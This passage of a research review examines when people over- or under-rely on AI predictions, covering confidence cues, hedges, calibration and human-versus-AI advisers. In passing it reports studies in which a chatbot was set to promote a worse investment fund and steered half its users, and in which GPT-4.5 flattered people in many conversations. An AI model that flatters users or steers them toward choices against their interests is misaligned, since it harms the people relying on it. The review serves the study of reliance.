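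However, the drop in giving may have little to do with the predictions themselves. Some participants learned that they would get no prediction because a human expert had found the tool unhelpful. They gave the least, about 29%.

These results limit Naito and Shirado's claim but don't contradict it. A person who knows the prediction can prove it wrong without losing anything, but when the prediction is secret and a reward depends on it, they can only try to be someone for whom the AI would have made a favourable prediction. Hiring systems and credit scores are often closer to the second case, because people know roughly which behaviour the system rewards but not what it has predicted about them.

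### Belief in invented predictions

People may also believe a prediction about themselves that has no basis. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) compared belief in AI predictions with belief in astrology. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 238. Participants gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with imaginary money. They then read three predictions about their future as investors, one supposedly based on their star sign, one on their personality and one on an AI analysis of their behaviour.

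All three predictions were fictitious. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and half that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Each introduction mentioned either the Moon and Saturn, a Myers-Briggs profile or "digital whispers", but the predictions that followed were much the same. Participants rated each one on seven-point scales for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it seemed.

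A typical participant rated a favourable AI prediction 5.1 for validity. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the source, so ratings depended more on whether the prediction was favourable than on whether it came from AI or astrology. An unfavourable AI prediction scored about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale, which suggests that participants did not accept AI predictions unquestioningly.

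People who believed one source tended to believe the others. With other measured traits held constant, participants rated the AI prediction 0.31 points higher for each additional point they gave the astrological prediction, and 0.46 points higher for each additional point they gave the personality prediction. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about paranormal belief rated the AI prediction's validity roughly 0.4 points higher, about the same as the effect of a one standard deviation difference in attitudes toward AI. Participants more interested in their own investing found the predictions more convincing, and more conscientious participants found them less convincing. A more analytic thinking style made no reliable difference.

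Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but the correlations have a more ordinary explanation. All three predictions contained the same claim about the same person. People who already see themselves as rational investors have a reason to agree with all three, and people who tend to agree with survey statements will do so too, whether or not they think AI resembles astrology. The shared wording doesn't explain the link with paranormal belief as well, but participants filled in the paranormal belief questionnaire after rating the predictions, and a habit of agreeing would raise both scores.

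The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept vague statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves. Astrologers have long benefited from it, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it applies here too. To find out how much the AI label adds, researchers would have to show some people the same text with no source. The experiment also measured only belief, so it can't show whether anyone would invest differently because of a prediction.

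### Human experts as predictors

The imaginary situations in the third study by Naito and Shirado also had a version in which people made the predictions, such as a personnel manager with years of hiring experience. Participants gave up the sure benefit in 36.6% of cases when the predictor was human and 26.7% when it was AI. The difference is modest (an odds ratio of 1.67, p = 0.032), and the money game never included a human predictor, but the result still counts against any claim that AI has a special authority. A prediction by anyone who seems competent appears to have this effect, and AI may matter mostly because it can make such predictions about millions of people cheaply.

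A predictor may not even need competence to carry authority. In a 2015 experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto, people paid for predictions of plainly random outcomes after a short run of correct ones. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), who cite that work in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested how the source of a track record changes the way people interpret it. They showed 900 people the same sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and attributed them to an AI forecasting share prices, a human forecaster or dice. Participants then decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

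A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human, less for an AI, and least for dice. So people take an AI's record into account when they can see it, and "whatever its accuracy" is too strong as a general description. Among the experiments by Naito and Shirado, only the five-round game begins to test whether an AI keeps its authority after people see contrary evidence.

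## How expressed confidence changes reliance

A system's track record shows how accurate its answers are overall, but most answers also include some sign of the system's confidence in that particular answer. The sign may be a percentage, a hedge such as "I'm not sure", a fluent tone, a long explanation, or the lack of any hedge.

The four explanations predict different effects of these cues. If people use weak predictions sensibly, confidence should influence them only to the extent that it matches accuracy, although someone with no record to check may reasonably take the confidence at face value. If people expect too much of AI, a confident answer should raise their estimate of its accuracy and a hedge should lower it, especially when they don't know the actual accuracy. If people fail to act on their doubts, a hedge should change their opinion of an answer more than how much they rely on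 it. If people treat AI predictions as authoritative regardless of their record, reliance should hardly depend on how confident the AI sounds.

### When a confidence cue is informative

Suppose a forecaster answers two-option questions and always claims to be 90% confident, but is right 60% of the time. A person who is right 70% of the time on their own disagrees with one of the forecasts, and the two make independent errors. If the forecaster were right 90% of the time, it would have a 79% chance of being right in this disagreement, and the person should switch. Since it is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 39%, and the person should keep their answer. Someone who believes the stated confidence and switches in every disagreement lowers their accuracy from 70% to 60%.

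A person who has learned about the gap between stated confidence and accuracy can read every "90%" as 60%. But the number doesn't help them decide which forecasts to accept, because it is the same for every forecast.

Another forecaster might say "95%" on half the questions and be right on 80% of those, and say "85%" on the other half and be right on 40%. Average confidence is again 90% and average accuracy 60%, so this forecaster is just as overconfident. But a person who follows only the 95% forecasts raises their accuracy from 70% to 75%.

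Confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy, but it should also discriminate, meaning that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The forecaster who always says "90%" scores 0.5, and the one whose confidence varies scores about 0.71. A forecaster who always said "60%" would be perfectly calibrated but still score 0.5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence discriminated better.

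### Percentages

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues changed an AI's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and chose which of three cities each one showed. They then saw the AI's suggestion, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone.

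| AI's average stated confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

A 20-point difference in stated confidence changed adoption by about 29 points, which is evidence against the idea that the AI label alone determines reliance. Overconfidence and underconfidence both reduced the benefit people got from the advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. They had not seen any correct answers, so they had little basis for judging it.

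The three groups rated the AI similarly for trust but used its advice at very different rates. If people had doubts that they didn't act on, one would expect trust ratings to differ between the groups while use of the advice stayed the same.

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed the correct answers during a practice phase. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. But they trusted its predictions less overall, when ideally they would have added or subtracted ten points from its stated confidence. They accepted bad advice from the overconfident AI less often but also rejected good advice more often, and their results didn't improve. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which merely displaying an AI's confidence reduced overreliance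 but increased underreliance, with no net gain.

Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't solve this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model had been least sure of. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The other two displays left agreement about the same but made people less confident in their own answers, and scores for each step also led people to check outside sources less. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

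The increase from shading words is odd, because the shading is meant as a warning. It may have happened because a word's score reflects how predictable the word was, not whether the claim containing it is true. A wrong answer in predictable language would have little red shading, so readers might think it had been checked.

### Hedges in words

Verbal hedges showed promise in an early experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how 404 people responded to a language model's expressions of uncertainty. They found that hedges, particularly first-person ones, reduced overreliance and made people's answers to medical questions more accurate.

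*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether it matters which answers an AI hedges. The study used recorded conversations from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one of 24, but the person can't see its choice. The 210 participants read these conversations from the person's point of view and decided whether to accept the AI's choice, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

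| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | How sure the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| The message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The description, with hedges where the model had reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
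| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

The two hedged versions used the same wording and sounded about equally unsure. In one, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, and people accepted far fewer wrong choices and only slightly fewer right ones. In the other, the researchers placed the hedges by the model's own reported uncertainty, which on these turns was no better than chance at separating right choices from wrong ones. People accepted right choices 19 points less often than with the description alone, and wrong choices only 7 points less often. They made the right decision about 54% of the time, slightly less than the 56% without hedges.

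This counts against the hope that any hedge helps by making people stop and think. It also shows that people acted on the doubts a hedge gave them, although this was easy here because they could ask a question without penalty and their choices didn't affect a real puzzle. The well-placed hedges were also better than any real system could produce, because they never appeared on a right choice. If people accepted unhedged wrong choices as often as they did with the description alone, they accepted only about 16% of the hedged wrong choices.

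### Long explanations, fluent tone and missing hedges

Most chatbot answers don't state how likely they are to be right, so users have to judge the system's confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. Across two experiments, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely.

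With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. Long explanations had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some responses had no explanation, only the answer and the confidence wording. People's confidence rose with surer wording and with longer explanations. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54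 compared with 0.57 for no explanation, a difference well within chance.

It makes sense to trust a longer explanation from a person, because someone who can give several reasons often knows more than someone who can't. But a language model can write a hundred words supporting either answer, so this habit misleads people when they apply it to a chatbot. This fits the view that people expect too much of AI because they misread its answers.

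Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could better recognize a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

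There is less evidence on the effect of fluent tone. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that coherent, confident language creates an illusion of competence, but this effect is hard to separate from the effects of length and missing hedges.

A missing hedge is weak evidence that an answer is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed. Over both versions, 44% of the answers they attempted were wrong. Among answers without a hedge, 40% were wrong, so the missing hedge told the reader very little. Three quarters of the wrong answers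 had no hedge. (The researchers had asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.)

Still, people seem to read plain statements as confident ones. In the puzzle study, the AI's original messages scored 86 out of 100 for how confident they sounded, and participants accepted its wrong choices as often as its right ones. The effect of particular phrases also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that reliance varied by language but was high in all of them.

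### The user's own confidence

How far people follow advice also depends on how confident they are in their own judgment. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,100 people judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic posts and strangers' incomes before and after seeing advice. Their own confidence and the confidence expressed in the advice were two of the main factors in how they responded. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites recent work suggesting that self-confidence may matter more than confidence in the AI.

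People who are unsure of their answer have good reason to switch to the AI's more often, since even a mediocre adviser may beat them on questions they find hard. But they have to know when they are likely to be wrong, and the confidence an AI displays may make that harder to judge.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, rating their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated. When working with the AI, participants rated their own confidence before seeing its prediction, but their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's. Some of this shift remained when they worked alone again. The shift was weaker among participants who saw the correct answers.

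The participants were right only about 64% of the time, and their accuracy didn't change. About three quarters of them were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its 80% confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer detectable once the AI appeared. Even an accurate confidence figure for the AI can therefore mislead people about their own accuracy. However, every group worked with the AI in the middle stage, so there was no control group, and practice or fatigue could explain part of the change.

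When the AI disagrees with a person, their confidence may fall instead. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test of this by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. *Decision Support Systems* published their study in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence and saw an estimate labelled as AI. The researchers, not an AI, had set this estimate above or below the participant's own prediction. Participants then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

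People became less confident in their predictions after receiving the advice, and those who rejected the advice lost the most confidence. Someone could therefore keep their prediction but be less sure of it, a change that weight of advice does not measure.

People who updated their beliefs sensibly would show much the same pattern. If a person is 70% sure and disagrees with an independent adviser who is right 60% of the time, they should keep their answer but become only about 61% sure of it. If they are 55% sure and the adviser is right 70% of the time, they should switch and be about 66% sure of the new answer. Disagreement therefore lowers people's confidence when they keep their answer but may raise it when they switch. This may also be why confidence rose in the earlier experiments in which people adopted an AI's wrong answers.

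Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly. The study had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from asking people to rate their confidence twice. People who rejected the advice had probably also started out more confident, so their confidence had more room to fall.

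### Whether current models' confidence is worth showing

Some models now state their confidence about as accurately as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could only be answered by someone who had been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better, and the one human tester scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.143, so its confidence helped to identify its errors. But five of the models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence every time, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was one of the newest models and had the worst score by far.

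Performance also depends on the task. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and gave each a probability. It then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. The probabilities had an AUC of 0.714, about the same as the more useful forecaster in the example above. That is a decent result, especially since the model had already left out conjectures it rated itself unlikely to settle.

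On ordinary question answering, the closely related GPT-5.6-sol behaves more like the forecaster who always says "90%". *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, and that almost all its answers fell in the top confidence band. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

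A stated percentage is worth showing only if someone has checked, for that model and that kind of question, that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The best current models sometimes pass this test, but a user who sees "98%" can't tell whether this is one of those times. Replacing the 98% with the measured accuracy of 82% would correct the overconfidence, but it wouldn't show which answers to reject. For forecasts, the check is also slow, because nobody can score a prediction until the outcome is known.

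## Whether people defer to AI more than to human advisers

Much of the behaviour described so far might be a response to advice in general rather than to AI. People rarely ignore an adviser completely, and someone who feels unsure may follow anybody who offers an answer. To test this, researchers give people comparable advice from a person and from a machine and compare how much each influences them. Some have found that people follow machines less than they follow other people, and some have found the reverse.

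In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their earnings to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Their participants made numerical estimates, such as how popular a song would be, and moved further toward advice they thought came from an algorithm than toward advice they thought came from people.

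The two results are compatible. People avoided the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but favored it when they had no record to judge. They may start with a high opinion of a machine and lose that opinion quickly. The studies also used different measures. One had people choose between two forecasters, and the other measured how far people moved their estimates toward a forecaster's.

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found a stronger kind of appreciation. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment. This often left them and others affected by the decision worse off.

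### Choosing an adviser and using the advice

Whether people favour human advice may depend on whether they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates experiments in which participants only evaluate advice from those in which they must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis reports a strong "human superiority effect" for decisions.

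This counts against the idea that AI has special authority once people have a decision to make. But people can favour human advice either by choosing a human adviser before seeing any advice or by giving human advice more weight after seeing it. The experiments below suggest that people often choose a human adviser but then give human advice no more weight than AI advice.

People usually choose a human adviser over an AI. MIT Sloan describes three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which most people preferred a human adviser to an AI of comparable competence, and would pay more for one. The preference reversed when getting help meant revealing something embarrassing. Who the human is also matters. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from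 an AI, mainly because they felt the partner cared about them.

LeCompte's *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors* summarises a 2019 survey by Nizan Packin, with 800 responses, in which respondents preferred algorithmic investment advisers to human brokers, even after poor performance. This is the opposite of the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, although a survey answer about poor performance is weaker evidence than a choice made after seeing it.

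### GPT-5 against untrained human advisers

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers in conversation. In it, 263 adults recruited online answered questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told both the human advisers and the AI to argue for whichever answer they were assigned. On 48% of questions, the human advisers had to argue against their own answer.

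Everyone saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer either all four times or twice. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person, who had been about 90% confident on average. The adviser was right in about half of these disagreements.

Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start, so they don't measure how often people switched. On the fifth question, where everyone disagreed with their adviser, people switched to the AI's answer about 71% of the time and to the human adviser's about 48% of the time.

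| Adviser | Right in the first four conversations | Switched on the fifth question |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 of 4 | 90% |
| AI | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Human | 4 of 4 | 51% |
| Human | 2 of 4 | 45% |

People deferred more to the AI than to the human even before either adviser had a track record. In the first conversation, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with the human.

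Jones and colleagues conclude that only the AI benefited from a good record. The AI was also the only adviser clearly hurt by a mixed record. In the group whose adviser was right half the time, the AI's switching rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the fifth. By then, it was only ten points ahead of human advisers with the same record. With groups of 77 and 53 people, that gap could easily be due to chance. If people deferred to AI regardless of its record, it shouldn't have lost most of its lead after two visible errors.

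People estimated that human and AI advisers with perfect records had made errors at similar rates, but rated the AI's reliability at 5.4 out of 7 and the human's at 4.3. One possible reason is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so they treat its past record as stronger evidence of how it will perform. Another is that the human advisers often couldn't explain their answers, even correct ones.

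The transcripts support the second explanation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. Even when arguing for a right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people when it was wrong, almost as many as the 65% that human advisers persuaded when they were right.

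Flattery was associated with success in the earlier experiments, but it probably explains little of GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of knowing that an adviser is an AI. The instructions called every adviser "an advisor". Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI, so its lead could come from its arguments, from people's opinion of AI, or from both. But people who had talked to a human did no better than chance, and 53% thought they had talked to an AI. They switched at similar rates whichever they believed (51% and 47%). This suggests that the belief alone had little effect, although the groups were small and the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random.

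The human advisers were also a weak comparison. They had no special knowledge of physics or probability, and often had to defend an answer they thought wrong. A physics teacher might have done much better. The experiment also left out human advisers who were wrong every time, so it doesn't show how many people would have followed one after four visible errors.

### Preferring a person but following the machine

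Investment advice is a useful test because people often say they want a human adviser, and researchers can measure how much money they move after receiving advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) compared stated preferences with responses to advice in two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game with a financial incentive. In each round, they chose how much to invest, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human adviser, and chose a final amount.

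Participants in the first experiment gave AI and human advice about the same weight, and the second experiment replicated this. The average weight of advice in the first experiment was 0.43.

The research grew to three experiments with more than 1,250 people and was published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in November 2026. Antipov (2026) says in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news report on the paper, that most participants preferred a human adviser, but AI and human advice influenced them about equally in all three experiments. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but AI advice didn't influence them any less.

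This may be weaker evidence than it looks that people follow advice they doubt. The average preference in the first experiment was only 57 out of 100, close to indifference. People can also prefer one adviser without thinking the other is bad. Someone who rates human advisers 7 out of 10 and AI advisers 6 would choose a human every time, but might reasonably give both kinds of advice almost equal weight, because weight of advice, unlike a choice, can reflect how small the difference is.

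People can also dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its investment advice. Musso and Kappes suggest this explanation themselves, according to Antipov. Worrying about AI's effect on jobs, for example, is no reason to discount a recommendation to invest more. Participants ignored their own doubts only if they doubted that the recommendation was any good, and a general preference or trust rating doesn't measure that.

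People who strongly preferred one type of adviser, human or AI, gave that type's advice more weight. The 2024 abstract of *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* also reports this for the combined 716 participants. So although the averages were equal, some people treated the two sources differently. How people said they intended to use the advice predicted their behaviour better than which adviser they preferred.

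Participants relied equally on AI and human advisers. This doesn't show that they relied too much on either, because the three experiments didn't test how accurate or profitable the recommendations were.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people, with money at stake, received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

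Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. This fits the view that people act on their expectations, though here they expected too little of AI rather than too much. It would also explain why surveys asking people which adviser they want are poor predictors of how they respond once they see the advice.

Seeing interim returns reduced the AI's lead. Merkle argues that these returns distract people from the quality of the recommendation, since a sensible investment can lose money for a while. This resembles algorithm aversion, except that a month of losses may be almost no evidence of the adviser's quality, unlike a wrong answer on a quiz, which is clearly an error.

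### The same forecast with a different source

If ChatGPT and a professional write different recommendations, people may follow ChatGPT's more often because its advice is better or clearer. Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi ruled this out by giving everyone the same forecast and changing only its stated source. Investors preferred human expertise in their study of 3,600 Americans, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024).

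In the main experiment, 1,800 people with investment experience estimated how much the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return over the next 12 months. They then read a forecast of 5%, with wording from a real Goldman Sachs market outlook, and estimated the return again. Some read that the bank's analysts had made the forecast, some that the analysts had made it using advanced AI tools, and some that an AI model had made it alone. The participants whose estimates came closest to the actual return could win €50.

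People moved their estimates less toward the forecast when AI was involved, and found the forecast less credible. Comparing the bank's analysts with the AI alone is not quite fair, because the bank is famous and the model is unnamed. Comparing analysts with and without AI tools is fairer, since the bank's name appears in both cases, and mentioning AI made the forecast less influential there too.

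In a further experiment, 600 people saw the forecast before learning its source, and they found it less credible once they learned that AI had made it. Calling the model ChatGPT in another experiment didn't make the forecast more credible. Investors who knew more about AI responded more to AI forecasts, as did women and Democrats.

Before reading the forecast, these participants rated AI about as capable as the bank's analysts on average, but slightly less trustworthy. If reliance depended only on expected ability, the AI label should have made little difference. Perhaps some people thought AI could make good forecasts but doubted this one, or wanted a person to be responsible for it.

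Experiments of this kind depend on participants noticing the label. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short text about nutrition had little effect. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so this is poor evidence that people don't care where advice comes from. This is less of a concern for Musso and Kappes, because their participants had just answered a question about human and AI advisers and then saw advice over many rounds.

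### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

Relying on AI as much as or more than on human advisers matters most when the advice is bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. The better fund always cost less overall, but this wasn't immediately obvious. The University of Bayreuth (2026), where the researchers work, reports that the online experiment had 3,700 participants, who earned more if they chose well.

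Some participants decided alone. Others had help from an AI chatbot, a chatbot described in the instructions as a bank's, or a human adviser. The researchers controlled whether the adviser promoted the better or the worse fund.

When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by more than 20 points. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). The two chatbot groups ended up about 50 points apart, so the recommendation must have determined the choice for roughly half of the people who used the chatbot.

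Human advisers also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively than the AI did. This matches the conversations with GPT-5, where bad advice from either source worked, but the AI's worked better. The human advisers had a financial incentive, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the difference than it would be for unpaid volunteers.

The bank's chatbot was just as influential as the ordinary one, even though participants learned that the bank had an interest in their choice. Perhaps they didn't connect this conflict of interest with the chatbot's arguments. They may also have assumed that a chatbot would get the costs right whoever owned it. Unlike most forecasts, this advice could be checked with arithmetic, so participants could have protected themselves without knowing the adviser's record.

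### Bank customers and private investors

Most of these experiments use small sums and invented funds. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give real customers investment advice. Some customers received advice from an AI alone, while others received AI advice on which a human banker had the final say.

Yang and colleagues found that involving bankers, who could overrule the AI's recommendations, didn't reduce the quality of the advice. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. The researchers attribute this to the appeal of human involvement, not to a belief that the banker had improved the advice. The bank didn't test advice from bankers working without AI, so the experiment shows the value of adding a person to an AI, but not how a banker alone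 compares with AI alone.

Verdickt and Stradi's results fit this well. People responded less to advice from human analysts when AI was added, and more to advice from an AI when a human was added.

But private investors do act on AI advice without a banker. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied the trading records of American investors whose platform had introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, comparing changes in the portfolios of people who began using it at different times. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. It also cut the expected return investors gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios.

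Those investors benefited from relying on AI, because advice to spread money across many companies is usually good. The study doesn't show whether a human adviser would have changed their portfolios as much, and investors chose for themselves whether to use the assistant.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't always stop people from relying on it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. In the survey, 73% acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate information, and 38% were happy to base an investment decision solely on its output. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 11% must have held both views. Some may have felt more protected than they were, since 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial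 information is regulated.

### Why the results disagree

In some of these experiments, the AI wrote the advice or argued for it, while in others researchers changed only who the advice was said to come from.

| Experiments | What differed between the advisers | Measure | Which had more influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Arguments in a conversation | Switching to the adviser's answer | AI |
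| Greubel and colleagues | Advice from a chatbot or a person | Choosing the promoted fund | AI |
| Merkle | ChatGPT's or a professional's recommendations | Following the recommendation | AI |
| Musso and Kappes | AI or human adviser | Weight of advice | Neither |
| Verdickt and Stradi | Stated source of the same forecast | Change in expected return | Human analysts |
| Yang and colleagues | AI alone, or AI with a banker's final say | Following the advice | AI with a banker |

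AI had more influence than human advisers in the three sets of experiments where people could respond to advice the AI had written. When people saw identical forecasts, they moved further toward the one from human analysts. This suggests that current AI systems often persuade people through what they write rather than through their authority as AI. However, this is a comparison between studies whose tasks and participants also differed.

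Labeling advice as coming from AI can evidently raise or lower people's reliance on it. Logg and colleagues found that advice had more influence when it was attributed to an algorithm, and Klingbeil and colleagues found the same for AI. In Naito and Shirado's imaginary scenarios, however, human predictors had more influence than AI.

The choice of human adviser may explain some of the differences. One experiment compared AI with an untrained participant, another with a famous bank's analysts and a third with a romantic partner.

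The systems being tested have also changed. Dietvorst and colleagues tested a statistical model in 2015, while Jones and colleagues used a chatbot that could answer objections at length. By 2026, people also had more experience with AI and better reasons to rely on it. Someone who gives GPT-5's answer to a physics question more weight than a random stranger's is probably right to do so, so greater reliance on AI is not necessarily overreliance.

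## Which interventions help people discount bad predictions

Almost anything that makes people more suspicious of an AI will make them follow fewer wrong predictions. A good intervention must do this without also making them reject correct ones, so studies need to measure both effects, but many report only the first.

The second number matters because most AI systems are right more often than they are wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people chose between two options with AI advice, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. If a warning made people reject an extra ten percentage points of both kinds of advice, they would avoid 1.3 errors and make 2.1 new ones in every hundred cases.

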